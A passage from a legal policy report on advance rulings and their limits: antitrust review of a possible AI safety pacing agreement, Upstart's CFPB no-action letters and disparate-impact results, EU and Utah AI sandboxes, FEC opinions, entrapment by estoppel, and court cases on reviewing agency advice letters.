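Some developers may see no need to request a letter. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three were reportedly working on an industry standards body. Lehane is probably right that the companies can discuss testing and security threats without a waiver, but his remark does not settle whether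 they may agree to slow down.

Officials have offered little hope of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because he thinks they want to keep out competitors. Woodward considers existing law adequate, although the Justice Department is weighing an update to its 2014 guidance on sharing cyber-threat information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this guidance covers technical information and does not necessarily resolve questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

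Two former enforcers also reject an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, argued existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) collects answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help, and two recommended business review letters. One wanted replies to be "prompt (!)", and the other lacked confidence in today's agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published the answers without names or a count, so they are better evidence of the range of expert views than of how common each view is.

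Another panellist, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. If that is correct, the Division could not approve a pacing agreement merely because it made AI safer. The developers would need an argument like Lawrence's, that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

### What a request would involve

Anthropic and any developers that joined it would have to give the Division their draft agreement, which would need to specify which capabilities trigger a pause, who tests for them and what ends the pause. If the agreement limited computing power or required developers to exchange release dates, the Division would want those details too, along with each developer's position in the market. The developers would also have to describe their oral understandings, which could include any reached in the talks Lehane described.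 The letter could not clear those earlier talks, because the Division reviews only future conduct.

Publication could seriously deter developers from requesting a review. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially in the summer to go public, according to Clubic, and investors would study any public file that described limits on future models. The developers could ask the Division to withhold sensitive details for a time, but the public would still learn of the review request when the Division published its reply.

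The wait might also defeat the purpose of requesting a letter. Amodei warned that AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months, and the Division usually took three to six months to respond even when the programme was running normally. Developers would therefore need something like the seven-day review offered for pandemic requests in 2020, but an agreement to slow an entire industry is harder to assess than most of those requests.

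Even if the Division replied favourably, others could still bring cases against the developers. The FTC could bring its own civil case, and its chairman has already expressed suspicion. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under state antitrust statutes. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their loss, known as treble damages. Customers might claim that a pause made them pay more for older models, and smaller developers might claim that the agreed standards shut them out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already objected to a few aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

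Foreign authorities could also act. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A pacing agreement would have the opposite aim, but a shared safety standard could have a similar effect if developers all agreed to meet it and none tried to exceed it. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the Antitrust Division, warned that AI developers could face a similar antitrust claim if they agreed with one another not to deploy safety measures.

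### Why a statute might be preferable

Congress could protect the developers from federal, state and private antitrust suits at once, which the Division cannot do through a business review letter. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest and most durable solution but acknowledges that congressional gridlock makes it unlikely.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already helps with joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the Division and the FTC can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. Developers could probably use the Act for joint tests of their models, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so an agreement to pause may fall outside it. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk and are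 agreed on by developers through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is another possible model, because it exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information or assistance relating to "a frontier model risk". This exemption would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability, but a promise to stop training a model might not count as information or assistance.

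The President could also act without a new law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But President Trump has dismissed the developers' safety concerns as a "hoax", so he is unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

Some of the Chamber's experts prefer guidance to legislation because technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. That flexibility helps agencies more than developers. A company that relies on a letter and delays a model by a year cannot get that year back if new officials change their minds, as they did twice over IEEE's patent policy.

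Developers could reduce the risk by asking only about joint testing and incident reports. The Division would find such a request easier to approve, but developers need its approval least for these activities.

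## An AI lender's no-action letter and regulatory sandboxes

In September 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, issued its first no-action letter to Upstart Network, whose machine-learning model helps lenders decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Upstart's request concerned how an AI system treats people, so it is a closer precedent for the developer of an AI agent than an antitrust request about an agreement between companies.

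### The legal doubt

Upstart arranges loans for banks and other lenders. When someone applies online, its model estimates the risk of default, then sets an interest rate and the most the person can borrow. The applicant gets an offer if the rate falls within the lender's limits. By 2020 the model used more than 800 variables, according to Upstart (2020). Many came from ordinary credit files, but others covered the applicant's education and employment history. These could help a recent graduate who has a good job but has never had a loan.

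The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender that never asks about race can still face a claim of "disparate impact", meaning that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient business justification. For example, if its lending model favoured graduates of universities with few Black students, it might reject more Black applicants. The lender could answer that education predicts repayment, but the claim might still succeed if a less harmful model would have met the lender's needs.

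Upstart accepted that the Act covered its model. It was unsure which test results would show a violation, because regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had set no firm thresholds for AI models. To answer Upstart's question, an official therefore had to consider how the model treated real applicants as well as the text of the law.

### The 2017 letter

When the CFPB announced the decision, it explained that a company could request a letter if its product might significantly benefit consumers and there was substantial uncertainty about how the law applied. D'Angelo (2017), the official in charge of supervision and enforcement, wrote in the letter that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action under the Act over the model Upstart had described.

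The letter gave Upstart little protection. It lasted three years, and staff could revoke it at any time for any reason, including a change to any material feature of the product. It did not bind the CFPB, and staff neither interpreted the Act nor endorsed Upstart's legal analysis. In these respects it resembled an SEC staff letter.

In return, Upstart had to keep testing the model, report to the CFPB every quarter and, according to LexBlog, notify officials before it even considered new variables. LexBlog described these duties as a lot to ask for such limited protection.

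### The results published in 2019

The CFPB released some of Upstart's findings in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*, after 22 months of reporting. Upstart had used its own pool of applicants to compare its model with a hypothetical "traditional" model that used only standard application and credit-file data and no machine learning.

| Group | Result under Upstart's model, compared with the traditional model |
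|---|---|
| All applicants | 27% more approvals; average interest rate (APR) on approved loans 16% lower |
| Each race, ethnicity and sex group tested | 23–29% more approvals; average APR 15–17% lower |
| Credit scores from 620 to 660 | About twice as many approvals |
| Applicants under 25 | 32% more likely to get approval |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more likely to get approval |

Upstart also checked whether its model produced larger disparities than the traditional one for minority applicants, women and people aged 62 or over. It found none that required further analysis under its compliance plan.

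These results are encouraging for access to credit, but the CFPB did not replicate them. Upstart built both the model and the benchmark. The compliance plan was confidential, so outsiders could not check how large a disparity would have required further analysis. The comparison also combined the effects of the new data and the machine learning, so it cannot show whether the education variables, which drew the most criticism, were needed.

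Approving more applicants in every group would not rule out disparate impact. Suppose a traditional model approves 400 of every 1,000 white applicants and 200 of every 1,000 Black applicants. If a new model raises both figures by 27%, it approves 508 and 254, and the gap between the groups grows from 200 to 254.

### The second letter

Upstart applied for a new letter in 2020 and reported that its model had approved 44% more people than the traditional one in 2019, up from 27% in 2018. The CFPB (2020) issued the second letter on 30 November, again for about three years.

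This letter protected Upstart much better. The CFPB itself, not just its staff, promised not to bring a discrimination case over the model as described, and stated that Upstart could reasonably rely on the promise. If the CFPB ended the letter, it would not penalise Upstart for its earlier actions under the letter, unless Upstart had failed to comply in good faith and this had caused consumers substantial injury. But the CFPB expressed no view on what the Act meant. The letter also applied only to Upstart, so it gave the banks that used the model no protection of their own.

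The duties grew too. Upstart agreed to:

- notify the CFPB of significant changes to the model before making them;
- supply technical documentation and regular reports on how the model and its customers were changing;
- test the model, or groups of its variables, for adverse impact and for accuracy in each group;
- look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs;
- keep comparing its approvals with those of other credit models;
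- give the CFPB access to the software code used to carry out the plan.

A company with no data scientists could hardly have met these terms. They gave the CFPB information about the inner workings of a commercial AI system that it would otherwise have had to get through its supervisory or enforcement powers.

### Why the letter ended

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables to the model. The CFPB wanted more time to review them. On 27 May, Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, according to Banking Dive. The shortened term would end three days later, so Upstart was in effect asking to end the letter. The CFPB ended it on 8 June.

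In its order, the CFPB wrote that Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" faster than an appropriate level of review would allow. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of regulatory affairs, gave a similar reason, saying the company needed to keep its risk models accurate during "a period of significant economic change".

The CFPB had partly created this conflict by deciding to review the model more strictly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the agency's explanation that the public might mistake the letter for a finding that the model was lawful. The CFPB thought that keeping the letter in place responsibly would require more rigorous monitoring, and so more time and staff. It had also just replaced the office that ran the programme and had called the letters ineffective. Upstart may have seen little point in waiting for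 a regulator that had lost confidence in the arrangement.

The CFPB stated that it had "not performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether the model violated the Act. It did not accuse Upstart of discrimination, but after almost five years of letters and reports, Upstart still had no official answer to its original question.

After several nonprofit groups objected to Upstart's use of educational data, the company agreed to a separate review by the law firm Relman Colfax, acting as an independent monitor. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) reports that the monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. The monitor and Upstart then could not agree on how to assess compliance with the Act, and the monitor ended the relationship.

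This finding may be consistent with the 2019 results, because Upstart had asked whether its model produced larger disparities than a traditional one. A model can pass that test while approving Black applicants less often than white ones. A disparity also does not prove a violation, because the lender may be able to justify it.

### A ruling on a model that keeps changing

The device maker carries out its spinoff once, so an IRS ruling can describe the whole transaction. Upstart's model had gone through nine major versions and numerous minor ones in the six years before the 2020 application, or about one major version every eight months. At that rate, a three-year letter would have had to cover four or five major versions.

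The letter required Upstart only to give notice of a significant change, but it protected the model "as described in the Application". Upstart could keep the old model, wait for the CFPB to review the new one, or deploy the new one and risk losing its protection. Waiting could harm borrowers as well as Upstart, because with an outdated model Upstart may overcharge reliable people and lend to others who cannot repay. But new variables are a likely source of new discrimination, so the CFPB had good reason to examine them before Upstart used them on more than a million loans a year.

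Officials could ease this conflict by approving a testing procedure instead of one version of a model. The lender would then stay protected after any update that passed the tests. Upstart's 2020 plan already included the tests, but apparently no passing threshold that bound the CFPB. To set one, the CFPB would have had to decide how much disparity the Act allows, a question it had avoided since 2017.

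The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for planned changes. High-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification normally requires a new one. Under Article 43, however, the provider of a system that continues to learn can describe planned changes in the original assessment, and those changes then do not count as a substantial modification. This would help with routine retraining on new loans, but it probably would not have helped Upstart in 2022 unless the company had foreseen the new variables when it first applied.

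An AI agent's developer would find it even harder to describe a stable system. The travel agent in the earlier example might treat sightseeing differently after its developer replaced its underlying model, rewrote its instructions or connected it to another booking service. A request to the Justice Department could describe one trip precisely, but one covering how the agent handles all such trips would have to specify which of these changes end the protection.

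### What CFPB staff and companies thought

The CFPB also ran a "compliance assistance sandbox" from 2019. An approval under this policy was much like an advance ruling. The CFPB concluded that a product, as described, complied with one of three statutes, and the company then had a statutory defence for acts done in good faith under the approval. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act was one of the three, so an approval could have given Upstart the legal answer that its no-action letters did not.

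In December 2020 the CFPB issued an approval to Payactiv, which gives workers early access to wages they have earned. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* explains that the CFPB concluded the service was not "credit", because Payactiv charged no mandatory fees and did not assess credit risk. In June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval, because the company seemed to be using it in its marketing to imply an endorsement. Payactiv asked to terminate the approval, and the CFPB agreed the same month.

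Few companies took part. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts ten no-action letters and similar orders from the office that ran both programmes. The CFPB let the two policies expire on 30 September 2022.

CFPB staff later gave Ray a harsh account of both the no-action letters and the sandbox. They called the sandbox experience "negative", because negotiating terms took a lot of resources and companies treated an approval as if it were a general rule. Companies that received no-action letters presented them as endorsements. The CFPB is the agency mentioned earlier that stopped giving individual answers for fear of favouring some firms. It could not give a letter to every company that deserved one, and the recipients tended to be wealthy, with lawyers who had often worked at the CFPB. It decided instead to publish plain-language guides and general interpretations, which smaller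 companies can use without a lawyer.

Ray interviewed staff while the leadership that had ended the programmes was still in charge, which may have influenced their answers. Upstart's history gives some support to their worry about favouritism. Other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its first letter, and it went public about two weeks after its second. The CFPB pointed to this sequence in 2025. But the letters may not have caused Upstart's growth, since a model that approves more borrowers at lower rates would attract lenders anyway.

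Companies valued the programmes more highly. Upstart told the CFPB that the first letter had been very valuable in dealing with legal uncertainty, and that it hoped the process would eventually produce clearer rules for all lenders that used AI. When the second letter ended, Hoopes said that the "process and rigor has made us a better company". ICBA, an association of community banks, had supported both policies because they encouraged innovation, according to its *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022).

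Upstart reasonably hoped for clearer rules, but the CFPB did not turn the company's reports into a published standard for testing AI lenders. Other lenders learned from the 2019 results that a model like Upstart's might widen access to credit, but they still did not know how much disparity the law would allow.

### The CFPB's policy in 2025 and 2026

On 10 January 2025, ten days before a change of administration, the CFPB reissued both policies with strict new conditions. Under the sandbox policy, it would not approve a product for one company alone and would invite competitors to apply. It would publish each application for 60 days of comment, and recipients could not advertise an approval. It would generally refuse companies represented by its own former lawyers.

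An approval would also lapse automatically if the company materially changed its product without first obtaining an amendment. The CFPB said this would guard against companies that negotiated terms for one product and then offered another. The condition would have made the problem of 2022 worse for a developer that updated its model often, because the developer would have lost its protection as soon as it deployed a major update that officials had not yet approved.

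The new policies lasted four months. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew them along with dozens of other guidance documents, as Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports. The CFPB (2025) said it withdrew these documents mainly to reduce the burden of compliance and because it was cutting back enforcement, so it saw "no pressing need" to keep its interpretations in effect.

The CFPB issued one enforcement action in 2025, compared with 27 in 2024, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From heavy hand to light touch*. In January 2026, Covington & Burling's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* reported that the bureau planned to rescind or revise many of its regulations and was still in court over large-scale layoffs. The bureau had taken steps to resume enforcement, but on very different terms.

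A lender in Upstart's position thus has less to fear from the CFPB than in 2017, but it no longer has a published procedure for asking the agency in advance. As with the bribery statute, a later administration could enforce the law more strictly. Venable also advises companies to keep watching state enforcement and private lawsuits.

### Testing under supervision

An authority issues an advance ruling on a plan that the requester has already worked out. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or operates its product for a limited time under an authority's supervision, usually on agreed terms. A sandbox is useful when the legal question depends on facts nobody has yet, such as how a new credit model will treat older applicants. It is less useful when the facts are clear and only the meaning of the law is in dispute, because testing the product won't resolve that dispute.

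Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. EU lawmakers have postponed the deadline for this from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, and have delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. A lender that waited for the last national sandboxes to open would have four months to test its model before those duties applied.

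The provider of an AI system first agrees a plan with the national authority. It then develops and tests the system, sometimes under real-world conditions, while officials help it identify risks and explain what the Act requires. The officials can suspend testing if a serious risk appears that cannot be effectively reduced. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the participants learned.

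The provider can use the exit report as evidence in a conformity assessment, and the assessors must take it into account favourably, but it does not certify compliance. The authority that writes the report has seen the system at work, whereas SEC staff rely on a requester's letter. But the report describes the system as it was during the test, so it will lose value as the provider changes the model.

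A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith also avoids administrative fines for infringing the AI Act. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on them. The provider remains liable for harm its experiment causes to others, so a loan applicant who suffered unlawful discrimination during the test could still seek compensation.

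Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company that wants to test an AI product. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it, and set out when the company must compensate users. The original statute limited agreements to 12 months, with one possible 12-month extension.

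| Arrangement | What the company learns or gains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart's 2020 letter | The CFPB will not bring a discrimination case over the described model | Whether the model is lawful; cases by states and private plaintiffs |
| EU sandbox under Article 57 | Supervised tests, official guidance, an exit report and protection from some fines | Compensation for harm; other laws whose authorities took no part |
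| Utah agreement | Reduced or delayed state penalties during a trial | Federal law, other states' laws and private claims outside the agreement |

In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. State law ordinarily reserves this work for licensed clinicians. The agreement mostly changes the consequences of breaking that rule, so it is closer to a waiver than to advice. It settles how Utah will treat the trial, but the federal Food and Drug Administration can still decide whether the software is a medical device.

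## What a favourable answer protects against

How well a favourable letter protects the device maker depends on whom it binds. Even if the company gives the authority everything it asks for and then carries out its plan, it could still end up in court. A new administration may take a stricter view, another agency may never have agreed, and a competitor or shareholder can sue without consulting any agency.

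### Whom each answer binds

Each row of the table describes a requester that disclosed all the relevant facts and kept to its plan. The CFPB row gives the terms of Upstart's 2020 letter, and the Labor row covers opinion letters on federal minimum wages and overtime. The last row covers the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance statutes in civil cases.

| Answer | Issuing office | Rest of the agency | Other agencies | Courts | Private plaintiffs | Can others rely on it? | Can the agency undo it for past acts? |
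|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust business review letter | Only by custom | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| SEC no-action letter | Only by custom | No | No | No | No | Sometimes, against the staff | Yes |
| IRS private letter ruling | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Rarely |
| Upstart's CFPB letter | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Justice Department opinion on foreign bribery | In part | In part | No | They must presume compliance | No | No | Only by rebutting the presumption |
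| Labor Department opinion letter | Yes | Yes | On federal wage claims | On federal wage claims | On federal wage claims | Yes, in similar situations | No |
| FEC advisory opinion | Yes | Yes | On campaign finance sanctions | On campaign finance sanctions | On campaign finance sanctions | Yes, if their activity is materially the same | No |

An agency can usually promise only that it won't take action itself, so protection against anyone else has to come from Congress. For Labor Department letters, the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 provides protection against private lawsuits. It gives employers a complete defence if they relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the Wage and Hour Division, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. The workers then lose back pay because of a letter they may never have seen, which helps explain why progressives disliked these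 letters.

An agency's custom of standing by its answers can also protect a requester. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, quotes the law professor Nicholas Parrillo's view that at the SEC "official legal reliability is weak, but de facto reliability is strong." But a lawyer suing for a shareholder has no reason to follow the staff's custom.

When the IRS revokes a ruling but leaves past acts alone, it also does so largely by choice. In *Automobile Club of Michigan v. Commissioner* (1957), the agency had told a motorists' club that it was exempt from income tax, then changed its mind and taxed the club for earlier years. The Supreme Court allowed this because the IRS had not abused its discretion. A taxpayer can therefore challenge a retroactive revocation, but must show more than reliance on the ruling.

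### Federal Election Commission opinions

If the device maker's political action committee, which collects contributions from executives and passes them to candidates, wants to accept money through a new payment app, it can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. Under 52 U.S.C. 30108, the FEC must answer a complete written request within 60 days, or within 20 if a candidate asks about an election less than 60 days away. It publishes each request and accepts public comments for ten days.

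If the committee follows a favourable opinion in good faith, it cannot face sanctions under the campaign finance statutes for doing so. Ray cites this provision as an example of advice that shields against enforcement. The protection applies whoever seeks the sanction, so the Justice Department could not avoid it by bringing a criminal case under the same statutes.

The same protection covers anyone whose activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects". Another company's committee could use the same app in the same way without requesting its own opinion, and so could an AI agent that handled contributions for hundreds of committees. Each would still have to judge which differences are material. If the second committee accepted larger contributions or let the app store donors' details differently, the opinion might not protect it.

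Because an opinion can protect so many people, Congress barred the FEC from using one to introduce a rule that is not already in the statutes or its regulations. To introduce a new rule, the FEC must issue a regulation, which Congress has a chance to review first.

An FEC advisory opinion does not protect the committee under state election law, tax law or the bribery statutes. The FEC's statutory duty to answer also does not guarantee an opinion, because issuing one takes the votes of four of the six commissioners, and no more than three may belong to one party. If they split evenly, the committee gets no opinion and no protection, even though the FEC has met its deadline. In May 2025, departures left the agency with fewer than four commissioners, so it could not issue any opinions.

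### A defence for people misled by officials

Someone charged with a crime after following official advice may have a defence, called "entrapment by estoppel", even if no statute protects that reliance. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to give fair warning of what it will punish, and the Supreme Court has applied that principle to people who relied on such advice.

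In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating subversive activities told witnesses they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. An Ohio statute had taken that privilege away, and the state convicted the witnesses for refusing. The Supreme Court held that convicting witnesses whom the commission had misled was "an indefensible sort of entrapment" by the state, and reversed their convictions.

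*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) concerned a state law that forbade certain demonstrations "near" a courthouse. The police chief of Baton Rouge told the Reverend B. Elton Cox that his civil rights march could gather across the street, about 100 feet from the courthouse steps, and the state then prosecuted him for gathering there. The Court observed that officials have to interpret a word as imprecise as "near" on the spot. It held that the state could not convict Cox for demonstrating where the police chief had told him he could.

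The Supreme Court extended the defence to companies in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). The company had discharged industrial waste into a river without a permit, which an 1899 statute prohibited. For years the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had published regulations suggesting that it covered only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the Corps' reading was too narrow but that the company should have had a chance to prove that the regulations misled it. The company had never asked the Corps for a ruling, so the defence can rest on general guidance as well as on a personal answer.

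The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 for states to adopt, contains a similar defence in section 2.04(3)(b). It protects a person who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The statement can be a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the officer or body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law. The defendant must prove the defence by a preponderance of the evidence. Many states have adopted some version of the Code, but Congress has not.

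Federal appeals courts word the constitutional defence in different ways. In *United States v. Batterjee* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required a defendant to show that:

- an official with authority to give the advice was involved;
- the official knew all the relevant facts;
- the official affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was lawful;
- the defendant relied on this;
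- the reliance was reasonable.

A typical staff letter meets some of these conditions more easily than others. Suppose SEC staff write to the device maker that they would not recommend action over its payments to the retired executive. They add that the letter expresses only their views and does not bind the Commission. The Justice Department, which brings criminal securities cases, then charges the company with using an unregistered broker.

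If the request was complete, the company can easily show that staff knew the facts. It can show reliance if it held back the payments until the letter arrived, though if an AI agent made the payments, a court would also have to decide whether the agent's reliance counts as the company's. The staff's authority is more doubtful because, although SEC staff administer the securities laws every day, prosecutors could argue that only the commissioners speak for the agency.

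The company probably could not show that anyone told it the payments were lawful, because in a no-action letter the staff states only what it plans to do. The company could show this with an interpretive letter stating that the executive is not a broker.

The disclaimer matters most to whether the reliance was reasonable, because it warned the company that the Commission might disagree. The company could answer that the disclaimer limits whom the letter binds but does not withdraw the staff's reading of the law. That gives the company an arguable defence if the letter was interpretive, but little if it was a pure no-action letter, which contains no reading of the law to rely on.

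Either letter could still help at trial, because a company that asked permission and followed the reply does not look like a wilful offender. Prosecutors in a criminal securities case generally have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

### Civil claims against the government

People who rely on bad advice fare much worse in civil cases. Between private parties, the doctrine of estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement if another person reasonably relied on it and would be harmed by the reversal. The Supreme Court has never ruled out estoppel against the federal government, but has made it very hard to establish.

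In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a home-care provider asked the insurer that processed its Medicare claims whether it could bill for wages that a federal job-training grant already covered. The insurer's manager said yes several times, but never in writing. The government later demanded about $71,000 back. The Court held that the provider had to repay the money, partly because it had never been entitled to it. The Court also thought that anyone seeking public funds on a doubtful point should get a written answer from the officials responsible.

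Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, lost six months of payments, worth $3,993, after relying on a written answer from a Navy personnel office. He had asked how much he could earn without losing the pension, and the office gave him out-of-date information, including an old form. He then took extra work as a school bus driver and exceeded the current limit. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution lets only Congress authorise payments from the Treasury. If an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had refused to provide. The Court also noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

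If the SEC sued the device maker over the executive, the company would be in a somewhat better position than Richmond, because it would be trying to avoid a penalty rather than asking for public money. But many lower courts also require "affirmative misconduct" by officials, meaning something worse than an honest mistake. Staff who gave a careful answer that their superiors later disagreed with have not committed such misconduct, so the company's better argument would be for a smaller penalty.

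If the SEC and the Justice Department both pursued the company over the same payments, an interpretive letter might defeat the criminal charge but do little against the civil claim. Most businesses that ask for advance rulings are worried about civil liability, where constitutional protection is weakest.

### Courts decide what the law means

An authority may stand by an answer that is wrong about the law. Harris County, Texas, wanted its deputy sheriffs to use up the paid time off they had earned for working overtime. It asked the Labor Department, which said the county could force them to only if they had agreed beforehand. The county went ahead anyway, and the deputies sued.

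In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Supreme Court sided with a county that had requested an opinion letter and then ignored the unfavourable answer. It held that such a letter lacks the force of law and deserves respect only as far as its reasoning persuades. Under the test from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges weigh how carefully the agency considered the question and whether it has been consistent. The county risked only a wage claim, however, and few executives would ignore an unfavourable letter about a bribery statute.

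A year later, the Court applied the same test to customs rulings in *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001). The customs service had let a company import day planners duty-free, then reclassified them as bound diaries and charged a tariff. Ray explains that the Court gave the new ruling only this limited respect because ruling letters lack the force of law, set no precedent and are issued in large numbers. Customs offices were issuing more than 10,000 a year, too many for each to reflect a considered judgment by the agency.

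*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) extended this scepticism to agencies' most formal decisions. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Court ended the doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently since Congress passed the law.

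*Loper Bright* had little direct effect on advice letters, since most had never qualified for *Chevron* deference. But many letters apply regulations, which are now easier to challenge. If a court strikes down the regulation, a requester who followed the letter may find that the letter was wrong too. A requester with an unfavourable letter is in a better position than before, because a judge who doubts the agency's reading no longer has to accept it merely because it is reasonable.

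A reliance statute protects the requester even if a court later rejects the agency's reading of the law. If a court rejected the FEC's reading of the campaign finance statutes, the device maker's committee would have to stop using its payment app but would owe no penalty for having used it. With only an ordinary staff letter, the committee could be penalised for that past use if the court disagreed with the staff.

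### Whether a requester can challenge an answer in court

A requester may want to challenge an unfavourable answer, or the withdrawal of a favourable one, in court before risking a violation. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people sue only over "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences or settles someone's rights or obligations. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether advice letters can meet this test.

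The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) concerned a letter from FTC staff about telemarketing. "Soundboard" technology lets a live agent talk to customers by playing recorded clips. In 2009, the company Call Assistant asked FTC staff whether a new rule against prerecorded sales calls covered such calls. Staff replied that it did not, relying on the company's statement that its agents heard every word and could interrupt a recording at any time.

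Consumers then complained that nobody answered their questions, and staff learned that many call-centre agents were handling several calls at once. Companies were also citing the 2009 letter as a defence in consumers' lawsuits. In November 2016, staff reversed their advice and gave the industry six months to comply. A trade association sued to keep the old letter in force.

The court dismissed the case two to one. The majority reasoned that staff had given only their own opinion, that the association could still ask the commissioners for theirs, and that the commissioners would have to vote before anyone brought an enforcement case. It also relied on the FTC's rules, under which only the Commission's own advice protects those who follow it. It added that the industry could not reasonably claim to have relied on the 2009 letter, because Call Assistant had never mentioned simultaneous calls.

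Judge Patricia Millett found this unrealistic. Staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the FTC's website, so companies had little chance of getting an answer from the commissioners. Under the 2016 letter, their calls would be illegal from a set date, which left them to close down or risk a penalty. She noted that the FTC can obtain penalties only from those who knew, or should have known, that they were breaking the rule. In her view, the 2009 letter had probably protected the industry from penalties for seven years, regardless of the formal rules. The 2016 letter instead exposed companies to penalties, since the FTC conceded that it could use the letter as evidence of a wilful violation.

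In *Data Marketing Partnership v. United States Department of Labor* (2022), the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result on a different kind of letter. A business collected data from people's devices and sold it to marketers. The people who supplied the data became limited partners, and the business wanted to offer them health insurance under the federal law on employee benefits, which would have displaced state insurance rules. It asked the Labor Department to confirm that the plan qualified and sued after 11 months without an answer. The department then replied that the plan did not qualify and that the partnership was a sham for selling insurance outside state regulation.

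The court held that the reply was final. Nobody higher in the department could review it, and under the department's own procedure requesters could "rely" on its opinions, so a favourable one would have limited what the department could do. The unfavourable opinion this requester received also had a legal consequence, because the requester lost that protection. The D.C. Circuit had reasoned similarly about an FEC opinion in *Unity08 v. FEC* (2010).

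The department then lost because it had ignored its own opinions from 1999 and 2006, which used a broader definition of a "working owner". The judges reasoned that an agency that expects courts to respect its letters must take those letters seriously itself. But the court did not order the department to approve the plan. In November 2022, four years after the request, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas was still directing the parties to identify which issues remained (*Data Marketing Partnership v. United States Department of Labor*, 2022).

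These two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the FTC's rules don't let people rely on staff advice, while the Labor Department's procedure did. The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)* (2023) is a clearer departure. In 2014, CFTC staff sent a New Zealand university a letter saying they would not recommend action over PredictIt, a small market in which people bet on political events. In August 2022, they withdrew the letter, saying only that the university had broken the letter's terms, and told PredictIt to close all contracts by February 2023.

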